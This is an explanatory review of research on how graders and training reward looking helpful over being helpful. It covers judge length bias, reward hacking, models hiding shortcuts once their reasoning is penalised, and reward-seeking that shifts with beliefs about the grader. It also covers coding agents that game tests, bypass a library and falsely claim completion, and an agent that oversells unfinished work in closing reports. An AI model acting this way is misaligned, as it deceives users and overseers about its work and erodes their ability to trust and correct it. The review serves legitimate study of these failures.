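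| Judge | Signed bias toward the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 | +0.44 |

All five judges preferred the full answer in at least 88% of the truncation pairs, so they can recognise missing content. Llama and the two Gemini models also preferred padding, which the objection explains only if the padding was useful. It might have been, since a second explanation of the same fact can help a beginner. Soumik had people judge the markdown pairs but not the padding pairs. Claude chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one out of 50 verdicts, a margin small enough to be chance.

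GPT-4o was neutral about padding here, but changes in length reversed more than a third of its verdicts in the Microsoft and Yonsei study. An unstable judge can reverse many verdicts and still have a neutral signed score, or the two sets of rewrites may have changed different things. This conflict is a reason not to quote either figure as GPT-4o's general length bias.

Fein and colleagues' maths test answers the objection more convincingly, because a solution's correctness is a matter of fact. Better arithmetic cannot explain the DeBERTa model's sudden success with long solutions, and the newer models' errors cannot be defended as a fair penalty for wordiness if they result in a wrong solution winning. This reasoning applies only to questions with checkable answers. Fein and colleagues point out that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing,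 which is where padding is most often a concern.

As a different precaution, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* has Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each rewritten pair again and keeps the pair only if the verdict matches the original human preference. This removes rewrites that made the worse answer better. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the judges that favoured padding in Soumik's test, so the filter may also have removed pairs in which length was especially persuasive. It discarded 209 of the 500 length pairs, and the reversal rates for the remaining 291 may be too low.

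Some tasks seem to favour shorter answers. *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks*, from Fronset, a company that sells model comparisons, found that judges' chosen answers were shorter than the rejected ones in 17 of 22 content tasks. In promotional campaigns, for example, the chosen outputs averaged 2,686 tokens (pieces of words) and the rejected ones 4,004. In one kind of document analysis, the chosen outputs were longer, at 6,009 tokens against 3,480. Like AlpacaEval's figures favouring longer answers, these are correlations and don't prove that length itself influenced the judges. The models that wrote the best advertising copy may just have written less of it. Still, the figures make it unsafe to assume that longer answers win in every task.

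### Benefits the grader cannot see

Nearly all of these tests keep the content of an answer fixed and change how it looks, so a changed verdict counts as a failure. To test for invisible help, researchers would instead need to keep the agent's report fixed, remove the log repair from the code, and check whether the judge's preference changed. A judge that gave the same verdict with and without the repair would count as robust by the standards of a rewriting test, even though it had missed the removal of a fix that prevents an outage.

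A few tests do change the substance. Soumik's truncation pairs remove real content. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) uses nine kinds of alteration, one of which makes the better answer worse, so the judge should change its verdict. In both cases, the damage is in the text the judge reads. An answer cut to 40% of its length is also likely to look incomplete, unlike a session whose report describes a working export button but whose code still has the growing log.

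Omission is a partial exception, because a comparison can make it visible. A judge that sees one answer with an unnecessary paragraph and one without it can prefer the shorter one. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't make this comparison, though it can still penalise a paragraph that looks superfluous.

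## Training experiments on optimising for approval

A grader's taste for length or formatting matters only if training passes it on to the model. Researchers can test this by comparing a model before and after training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did so with small Llama language models and three sets of comparisons: people's judgements of answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and automatically generated preferences between assistant replies. They fitted a reward model to each set and trained the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm at the time for the last step of RLHF.

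Answers got longer in all three cases, most sharply for general questions, where the average rose from 100 tokens to 230. The reward also rose. To find out how much of that rise came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers into 20-token bands and compared rewards only within each band. This left 2% of the rise for general questions, 27% for assistant replies and 53% for technical answers, which were already close to the length limit before training.

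They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

For general questions they set the target $L$ to 156 tokens. An answer of exactly that length scores 1 and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5, regardless of content. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the starting model's, with the method's average answer length in brackets.

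| Method | General questions | Technical answers | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Rewarding length alone reproduced 6 of the 8 points gained on general questions and all of the gain in the other two settings. However, the judges were language models simulating human raters, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may also favour longer answers.

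The last row of the table shows that length alone did not determine the judges' preferences. For general questions and assistant replies, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than length-only training did, but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model explains this, because it discourages easy ways to add length, such as repetition, and leaves the model to become more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, answers in those two settings grew to more than 160 tokens and the win rates fell to 53% and 51%. Rewarding length, a crude visible feature, therefore seems to have improved other qualities that the reward did not measure, at least in these judges' opinion.

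*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, cites the experiment as evidence that most of RLHF's contribution to helpfulness comes from longer answers. That claim is too strong, given the technical answers and the poor results of the longest-of-eight method. The paper also cites an estimate that average output length has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, and about fivefold for models that reason at length before answering. Much of this growth may be reasoning that makes answers more accurate, and some may come from the way GRPO is calculated, so it is weak evidence of what graders prefer.

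The reward models in the experiment were also weak by current standards. The one for general questions predicted people's choices only 61.5% of the time. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalise padding in maths solutions, so a policy trained on them might learn to write shorter solutions.

### Qualities that rise or fall with the reward

Length-only training could have changed other qualities because they tended to accompany length in the starting model's answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait:

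$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}\left[w\,\Delta z\right]$$

$z$ measures how strongly an output shows a trait, and $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability, scaled to average 1. The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to become more likely. The remaining term covers changes in the trait itself, and is zero for the log repair because a given session either contains the repair or doesn't.

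The equation reproduces the invented figures from the opening section, where training made answers with visible help four times as likely relative to the rest. Here $w = 1.6$ for answers with visible help and $w = 0.4$ for the others. If the two kinds of help mostly occur in different answers, the covariance between $w$ and invisible help is −0.18, so the share of answers with invisible help falls from 50% to 32%.

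The researchers trained a model on school maths problems and tracked features of its internal activity. In one test, they held each output's feature scores fixed, so that only selection among outputs could change the averages. A feature's initial correlation with correct answers predicted whether training raised or lowered its average, although the size and course of the change varied between features. If this also holds for an agent's work, a developer could check before training whether sessions containing unseen repairs tend to score well or badly, and so predict whether such repairs will become more common. The prediction could fail later in training, because the correlation can change.

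Other work suggests that researchers can partly predict what a model will learn from comparison data. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, studied Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. Safety-related values became stronger while the model imitated example answers and weaker during DPO. From the DPO dataset alone, they predicted changes in the model's values with a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. None of this work measures invisible help, but it supports the idea that training transmits preferences in the data, including ones that nobody deliberately chose.

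### Approval without correctness

Singhal and colleagues used simulated raters and did not measure whether answers were correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* used human raters and tasks with known correct answers. In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it and write their own tests.

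For question answering, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

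| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' errors, before → after training | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

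Correctness barely improved, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. Raters' comments suggest that the trained models sometimes won approval with arguments that cited selected or invented evidence, or with programs that passed the raters' own tests but failed on harder cases. The models mostly just appeared more helpful, since raters judged wrong answers to be correct.

The programming result also has some bearing on invisible help. Handling difficult cases is a real benefit that a grader with two easy tests can't detect, and training on those tests did little to improve how well the model handled them. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which would make them harder for the next programmer to work with. But the experimental setup gave the model another reason to write dense code, so this isn't direct evidence that invisible help shrank.

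*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a review on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, points out that the original experiment limited programs to 384 tokens. This limit may have favoured dense programs regardless of what the grader could see. The experiment's setup also cut off the descriptions of about a third of the programming problems.

The reviewers found more serious faults in the question-answering task. The software shortened the stories so much that, in about 87% of cases, the policy lacked the information to choose the right answer. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The paper's first author told the reviewers that human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full story, but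 the reviewers reply that those judges had other help.

They reran the experiment with the general reward model, giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to a newer version of Llama and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen while the reward rose. That earlier result is an example of *reward hacking*, which means raising the training score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

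When the reviewers kept the newer model but again removed most of the story, accuracy stayed near chance, so the full story made a large difference to what the model could learn in training. But the reward hacking did not return, so the choice of model or the added reasoning must partly explain why it disappeared. Because the reviewers restored the story to the policy and the grader together, their results do not show how much of the improvement came from giving the grader more of the story.

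They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. The original results are still useful evidence that training can raise approval without raising correctness when the grader cannot check the answer, but we can infer little about ordinary RLHF from the size of the effect.

### Reports of findings and reports of reasoning

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) report a more recent experiment at Anthropic, in which they trained Haiku 4.5 as an auditor that questions a target model and looks for undesirable behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, using one reward based on how concerning the findings were and another based on whether the auditor identified a behaviour that the researchers had planted. Both rewards led the auditor to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions that it had not established.

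An auditor that examines a harmless model and reports no problem has done useful work, but there is little visible evidence of it. A reward based on how concerning the findings are gives no credit for this restraint. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same target worked better, but Rosu and Wang still had to include harmless targets in training to keep false alarms rare. In their best version, which devoted half of the training to harmless targets, the auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Training can therefore preserve restraint if some of the cases call for it and the grader can identify them.

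Training that penalises the display of bad behaviour can make a model less likely to disclose it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

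According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. That comparison is the best evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run.

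The number of shortcuts the model took openly may have fallen by much less than the 61% fall in wording. If the total number of shortcuts rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, then with the silent shares that Google reports, the number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, or 10%. The rest of the fall in wording could come from briefer mentions, or from fewer solutions in which the model considered a shortcut but didn't take it.

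Training made the model's reasoning look better, but its work did not improve and may have got worse. Although this experiment concerns hidden misconduct rather than hidden help, it separates what a model does from what it shows more clearly than the other experiments do.

### Beliefs about the grader

Everything so far could happen to a model that doesn't know it is being graded. But a capable model might also base its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeking agent could neglect the log repair in a situation it never encountered in training, because it expects nobody to check.

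Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour alone. If the grader rewards what users want, a model trying to serve users will behave the same way as one trying to satisfy the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't reliably distinguish them, because a model may suspect it is being tested and choose what it thinks the testers want.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed the models' beliefs through further training instead. They wrote fictional articles, papers and textbook passages that described what the grader and another authority prefer. One copy of a model learned from documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026),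 defines the *grader gap* as

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The feature $f$ might be the use of list comprehensions. $G_f, D_{\neg f}$ describes the copy that believes the grader wants the feature and the developer wants its opposite. If that copy uses list comprehensions 70% of the time and the other copy does so 30% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that ignores both the grader and the developer has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the developer has a negative gap.

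Making the two authorities disagree rules out some simpler explanations. If the documents described only a grader that likes list comprehensions, a model might start using them because it inferred that users like them too, or because the documents mentioned them so often.

The researchers applied this method to successive checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests and three neutral features of coding style, the model increasingly sided with the grader during training, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gap changed comparatively little. The model had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authorities in general.

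The effect also appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
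| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both rows, the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. At the late checkpoint, the 9% result depended heavily on the model's belief about grading, though it would look reassuring in an ordinary safety test. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues checked the gap measure by testing it on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to reward hack. This model's average gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to hack less thoroughly. Højmark's team also trained three models to defer to the user, the grader or OpenAI's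 leadership. On short Python tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it had been trained to defer to.

The o3 result may not apply to released assistants, for several reasons. Safety training might reduce the gap, although the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, a released model, already had a gap of 33 points. The instilled preferences were also odd. A model may defer less to a company's leadership about loops than about a serious matter, though the promise-breaking test weakens this objection. In a reply to the forum post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a reader asks whether the method works only because models haven't yet learned to distrust their training documents. It may become less reliable if developers start using it routinely.

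A replication attempt also failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards and did not find the effect. This suggests that such training doesn't necessarily produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the original finding, because this was a course project on a single family of models and Olmo's reinforcement learning was probably much less extensive than o3's.

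*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tracks how often the model mentions that somebody may be testing it. Those mentions became much more common when the model learned from example answers, collapsed during DPO, and rose again with reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled them. Together with the Olmo result, this suggests that a model can become more aware of tests without becoming more inclined to follow a grader's preferences.

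Even strong reward-seeking would not always favour visible help, because it makes a model's unseen work depend on what the model believes its grader will check. An agent that believes its grader reads every changed line has a reason to repair the log, even if nobody reads the code. If it believes the grader reads only the final message, it has a reason to spend its effort there instead.

### The experiment that is missing

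None of these experiments gives a model a choice between equally valuable kinds of help that differ only in whether the grader can see them, and then compares its choices across checkpoints. Singhal and colleagues rewarded length without measuring anything the grader could not see. The question-answering study measured correctness, but withheld the story from both the policy and the grader. Højmark and colleagues varied what the grader likes, but not what it can see. Experiments that delay the rating until the rater knows the outcome do change whether a benefit is visible at the time of rating, but they are designed to test a remedy.

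A direct test would need many small software projects, each with two equally serious faults that are equally hard to repair. Researchers would choose at random which fault the grader's tests cover, so that the agent could not do well just by learning to prefer one type of repair. They would train one copy of the agent with this grader and another with a grader that checks both faults. They would limit the time so that repairing both is difficult, and count each copy's repairs on new projects at each checkpoint. If the copy with the partial grader repaired more of the covered faults than the other copy, training would have taught it to prefer visible help. Training would have reduced invisible help only if that copy also repaired fewer of the uncovered faults than the other copy.

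In this comparison, the agent can learn to treat the two faults differently only if it can tell which one the grader will check, for example from a mention in the user's request. The method of Højmark and colleagues could instead give the agent beliefs about what graders check. One copy would learn from documents in which graders read only an agent's final message, and another from documents in which they read all the code. The difference in how often the two copies repair the log would measure how much unseen work depends on expecting to be checked, though it would miss any habit that training instilled without the model forming a belief about its grader.

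## Experiments on how coding agents treat unchecked work

In software, researchers can measure work that a grader misses. Tests check what a program does in particular situations, and researchers can separately inspect qualities that the tests ignore, such as whether another programmer could reuse the code. If the web shop's tests covered only the export button, a researcher could still check the log code to see whether the agent had repaired it. Most such experiments use agents that have already been trained, so they show how agents treat unchecked work but not how training shaped that behaviour.

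### A library rebuilt under 222 tests

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had two coding agents port a Microsoft data table for web pages from the React web framework to Angular. Users of the table can sort and select rows, resize columns and move around with the keyboard. The instructions were to build a library of parts that other programmers can use in their own pages, and they explicitly ruled out one large demo.

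The researchers scored each result with 222 automated tests. A library does nothing until a page uses it, so the tests operate a demo page. They check how the table behaves, but they can't detect whether the code behind it is in the library or in the demo. This makes the help the user asked for, a reusable library, invisible in the test score.

Both agents ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each attempted the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs. In one condition the agent had no tests. In the other two it could run the tests any number of times and see which ones passed, but could not read their code. The prompt for one of these two conditions described the tests as a development aid and not the goal. The prompt for the other left out that warning and some of the advice on how to work.

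| Agent | Access to the tests | Scores out of 222 | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 165, 177, 189 | No demo |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | No demo |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with the warning | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
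| GPT-5.5 | Yes, without the warning | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

Agents without access to the tests built real libraries, but each library failed between 33 and 74 tests. When agents had access, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In the other run, GPT-5.5 never used the tests, finished in about nine minutes and produced a library that scored 161.

The researchers then checked four features in each run: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. In 7 of the 11 runs that used the tests, the demo handled at least one of these features itself. Across all 11 runs, it did so for 20 of the 44 features. In 12 of those 20 cases, the library had its own version, which the demo never called. In the other 8, the library had no working version. One GPT-5.5 run put everything into a single 1,758-line file and delivered no library, yet its closing message listed sorting, selection and resizing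 among the parts it had built.

To confirm that a library feature was unused, the researchers replaced its code with a *no-op*, a stand-in that does nothing, and reran the relevant tests. In all 12 cases, every test still passed. When they did the same to three features that the demos used, between 7 and 15 tests failed.

Agents with access to the 222 tests also left out smaller parts of the project. All three Claude runs without access included a package manifest (the file that lets other programmers install the library) and 10 or 11 files of self-written tests. None of Claude's six runs with access included either, even when the demo used the library properly. GPT-5.5 also wrote no tests of its own when it had access. Leaving out tests is partly reasonable, since the agent already had a better way to check its work and a user who keeps the 222 tests loses little. The missing manifests may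 partly reflect a different choice of tools for setting up the project.

The main comparison is weaker than the table suggests. The runs without access to the tests delivered no demo, so Ma and colleagues wrote a demo for each run and had it call the library. Only the other two conditions could therefore produce a demo that ignored the library. A fairer comparison is how often the library lacked the feature entirely. With access to the tests, this happened in 8 of 48 cases. Without access, it happened in 1 of 24, if we count a Claude library that had no code for moving around with the arrow keys. The feature was still missing more often with access, but the 8 cases come from only three runs.

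The researchers also did not score the 12 unused library features separately. The no-op check proves only that the tests never used these features. Sorting, for example, might work well in one of these libraries, but a perfect score would be no evidence of it.

A lack of time does not explain the neglect. Claude spent 17 to 27 minutes on the task without tests and 65 to 221 minutes with them. It ran the tests between 35 and 114 times, and no run hit a time or token limit. The effort model discussed earlier assumes a fixed budget, but here total effort rose severalfold and the agents still dropped parts of the job that the tests did not cover. In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote that it planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", where the harness is the test program.

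GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in five of its six runs with access, and Claude in two of six. Claude did so only in runs without the warning. The warning may have helped, but three runs per condition are too few to tell, and the prompts also differed in other ways. The experiment shows that two current agents can behave this way on one task, but Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behavior is elsewhere.

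### What agents report and leave out

A user could still discover a missing library if the agent admitted it in its closing message. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares such messages with what agents did. Confirmed false claims of completion ranged from 17 for Anthropic's Opus to 55 for its Sonnet, and every model made some even in runs that earned full marks. Although Sonnet made the most false claims, it was among the models least likely to game the task itself. The evaluation classed 14% of its runs as gaming, compared with 51% for OpenAI's GPT-Sol. About half of Sonnet's false claims were mild, such as reporting that all checks had passed when its own figures were slightly below the target. The other models' false claims more often concealed a concrete defect.

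Other researchers tested 20 models on what they disclose when something has gone wrong. In one test, the agent had to fix a billing bug and confirm that all tests passed, but the test suite could not run. In another, the agent had made a search page faster but broken one test, and had to describe its changes. A good report would mention these problems, even though they make the work look worse. Across the researchers' tests, many models wrote misleading reports.

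The most detailed figures are for DeepSeek v4 Pro. In 22 of 175 sessions (13%) where a user asked for a screenshot of a new design and the agent had no working browser, the agent failed to mention that the image was a placeholder. In a separate task, the agent had to make a dashboard load faster, but interference from other programs made its speed measurements unreliable. The researchers reran the end of one such session 100 times, and in 38 of the reruns the agent's description of its work included invented measurements. Its written reasoning usually contained no plan to mislead, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

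Another dashboard experiment tested whether the agent's behaviour depends on being checked. The agent was instructed to submit its work only if it met a speed target, and the project's notes mentioned that the automatic check of speed and appearance was switched off. In one session the agent met the target by spoiling the dashboard's appearance, and submitted the work anyway. The researchers reran the session many times from just before that decision. A message that the check was back on eliminated the behaviour, while a message that it was still off had little effect.

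This is direct evidence that an expected check can change what an agent does, but it starts from a rare event that occurred in only 2 of 77 full sessions. In a different session, with the unreliable measurements, announcing the check did not help. The agent submitted unverified work in 73 of 96 reruns without the announcement and 55 of 57 with it. It often reasoned that the check would settle the matter, and an expected check gives an agent no reason to hold back work it already believes is good enough.

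Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses the term *apparent-success-seeking* for behaviour aimed at looking successful, possibly at the expense of succeeding. A small experiment tests for it with an ordinary request. The user has a prompt that makes a language model classify messages as spam or legitimate mail. The user shows the assistant this prompt and a set of test messages, and asks for about ten new and varied examples to add to the prompt. Copying test messages into the prompt would raise the test score without making the classifier any better at unfamiliar mail.

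| Model | Copied test messages | Disclosed the copying | Copied again after the user objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Qwen3-coder | 15 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Two of the four models never copied, so assistants do not inevitably behave this way. However, twenty sessions cannot rule out a low rate of copying, because a model that copied 14% of the time would still have a 5% chance of not copying in any of them. Claude's examples also followed the wording of the test messages closely without repeating them. The experiment did not run the finished classifiers on new mail, so it measured how often the models copied but not how much the user lost.

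### Code that becomes harder to change

The user of the spam classifier could find the copied messages by reading the prompt. A poor design is harder to notice because it causes trouble only when somebody has to change the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this by making agents extend their own work. It tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight steps. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files and later adds other languages, so an agent that built Python's rules into every part of the program must rewrite much of it. The agents never saw the tests or their results.

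The researchers measured two kinds of decay at each step. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. *Erosion* is the share of the program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions:

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\text{total mass of functions with complexity above 10}}{\text{total mass of all functions}}, \qquad \text{mass} = \text{complexity} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

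Complexity here is the number of independent routes through a function, which grows with every "if" and loop. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and ten small ones with complexity 3 and 9 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a total of 90, so erosion is 200/290, or 69%, which is close to the agents' average.

| | Agents | 473 open-source Python projects |
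|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

In one problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, as the agent kept adding near-identical branches instead of moving the shared logic into a separate function. The comparison with human projects is only approximate, because the agents added a whole feature to a new program at each step, whereas a change to an established project may be tiny and may already have passed a colleague's review.

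The agents could write cleaner code than they did with the ordinary prompt. In three GPT models, a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid reduced verbosity by 28% to 36% and erosion by 34% to 58%. But the code usually still got worse from step to step, with GPT-5.4 the only exception.

It is less clear whether the cleaner code was useful. If good structure makes a program easier to extend, the agents with the stricter prompt should have done better on later steps. Instead, the share of steps at which they passed every test fell by 2.4 percentage points on average. The benefit may take more than eight steps to appear, or may go mainly to human programmers, who find a 240-line function harder to follow than an agent does. Orlanski and colleagues measured properties that usually accompany maintainable code, but did not test whether people found the code easier to maintain.

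Their results also reverse the order of the two agents in the library experiment. GPT-5.5, which usually bypassed the library, had the lowest erosion (0.49) and verbosity (0.32) of all 15 models, while Opus 4.7 scored 0.76 and 0.48. The models ran in different software in the two studies, but the reversal makes it doubtful that a model takes the same care with all unchecked work.

In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at whether AI models write more code than a single repair needs. They compared successful AI patches (sets of code changes) with human-written ones on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects. They excluded tests, new files and anything that was not Python. For every model, more than 15% of the successful patches were over one and a half times as long as the human version, and newer models tended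 to write longer patches.

Two AI judges then classified why patches were longer than the human version, often giving several reasons for the same patch. They found wordy code in around 60% of the longer patches, changes beyond the request in 50% to 65%, unnecessary safeguards in 20% to 30%, and excessive comments or documentation in a similar share.

Some of this excess could be invisible help. The researchers told the judges to assume that the human patch was minimal and optimal, so any extra protection against bad input counted as bloat. By the same standard, the web shop agent's log repair would count as a change beyond the request. Wordy code and comments that restate the obvious are better evidence of waste, but the judges still compared each patch with a single human solution.

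Both judges found at least one difference in behaviour from the human version in 57% of the patches that passed the tests, and about a fifth of the patches lacked something the human version included. A difference is not necessarily an error, because the original request often allowed more than one reasonable solution. Wang and colleagues found such differences more often in newer models, so better test scores had not brought the untested behaviour closer to the human solution.

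### Tests in the task and tests in training

Giving an agent tests it can run may change its work even if training never taught it to favour tested work. A human contractor given the same 222 tests might also polish the demo and neglect the library. Every run in the library experiment used an already trained model, so the differences between conditions come from the tests and the prompts. Ma and colleagues therefore leave open whether training on test results produced the behaviour.

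The dashboard experiment has the same limit. It compared one trained model with itself, under different beliefs about whether a check would run. The spam-classifier experiment gave different models the same request, and violations ranged from 0 to 15 in 20 sessions, depending on the model. That range must come from how developers built or trained the models. But the models differ in size, data and many stages of training, so a grader that rewards visible success is not necessarily the cause.

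*SlopCodeBench* comes closer to ruling out an effect of tests in the task, because its agents could not see any tests. Their neglect of structure must have another source, such as training that rewarded passing tests, the untidy code they learned from, or the difficulty of planning for unknown requirements. Distinguishing these explanations would require a version of the same model from before feedback training, which the benchmark lacks. The growth of patches in newer models is consistent with an effect of training, but it is only a correlation with release date. Tests are an especially unlikely cause of needless comments, since comments never help a program pass them. If feedback training encouraged such comments, the likelier source is raters or AI judges who read the code.

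Training can probably create related problems. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that developers have begun to encounter reward hacking as they use reinforcement learning more heavily for software tasks. This shows a risk that agents will exploit a flawed test, but not that training on a sound test makes an agent neglect everything else.

Researchers could separate the two effects by repeating the library experiment on one model before and after reinforcement learning. Suppose access to the tests reduces the share of features in the library by 10 percentage points before training and by 40 points afterwards. Training would then have increased the effect of the tests by 30 points. If the share in runs without tests was also lower after training, then training would have weakened the model's habit of building reusable code as well. The model would have to be able to build the library before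 training, so researchers would probably need a simpler task than Microsoft's data table.

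## Observations of released AI systems

The coding experiments used tasks that researchers designed, but people who use released systems can report whether the same behaviour occurs in their own work. Their reports can establish that it occurs, but not that feedback training caused it, because users see only the finished system, after a developer has combined several kinds of training.

### Overselling by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

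*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, is a detailed user's report by Ryan Greenblatt, based mostly on his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then reported that it had finished. Its closing message often had a long list of completed steps, sometimes with checkmarks, which implied success without giving much information. It usually played down the missing parts or didn't mention them. Opus 4.6 still did this, but less.

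In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept calling the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. The agent did no testing of its own and did not build the interruptions he had asked for. It reported that it had kept the old functions "for backward compatibility". When he asked directly whether it had converted the program, it said that it had not.

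Agents often acknowledged a gap as soon as he asked about it. One agent built a set of puzzle questions whose wording gave away part of the solution. When he asked to see some of the data, it showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw. When he then asked whether it noticed any issues, it identified the flaw immediately.

Greenblatt also used separate AI agents as reviewers. They helped, but they sometimes concluded from a write-up that an agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told them to look for that kind of cheating. Their assessments could correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. A developer who used reviewers like these as judges in training would be rewarding models for how their work looked in the write-up.

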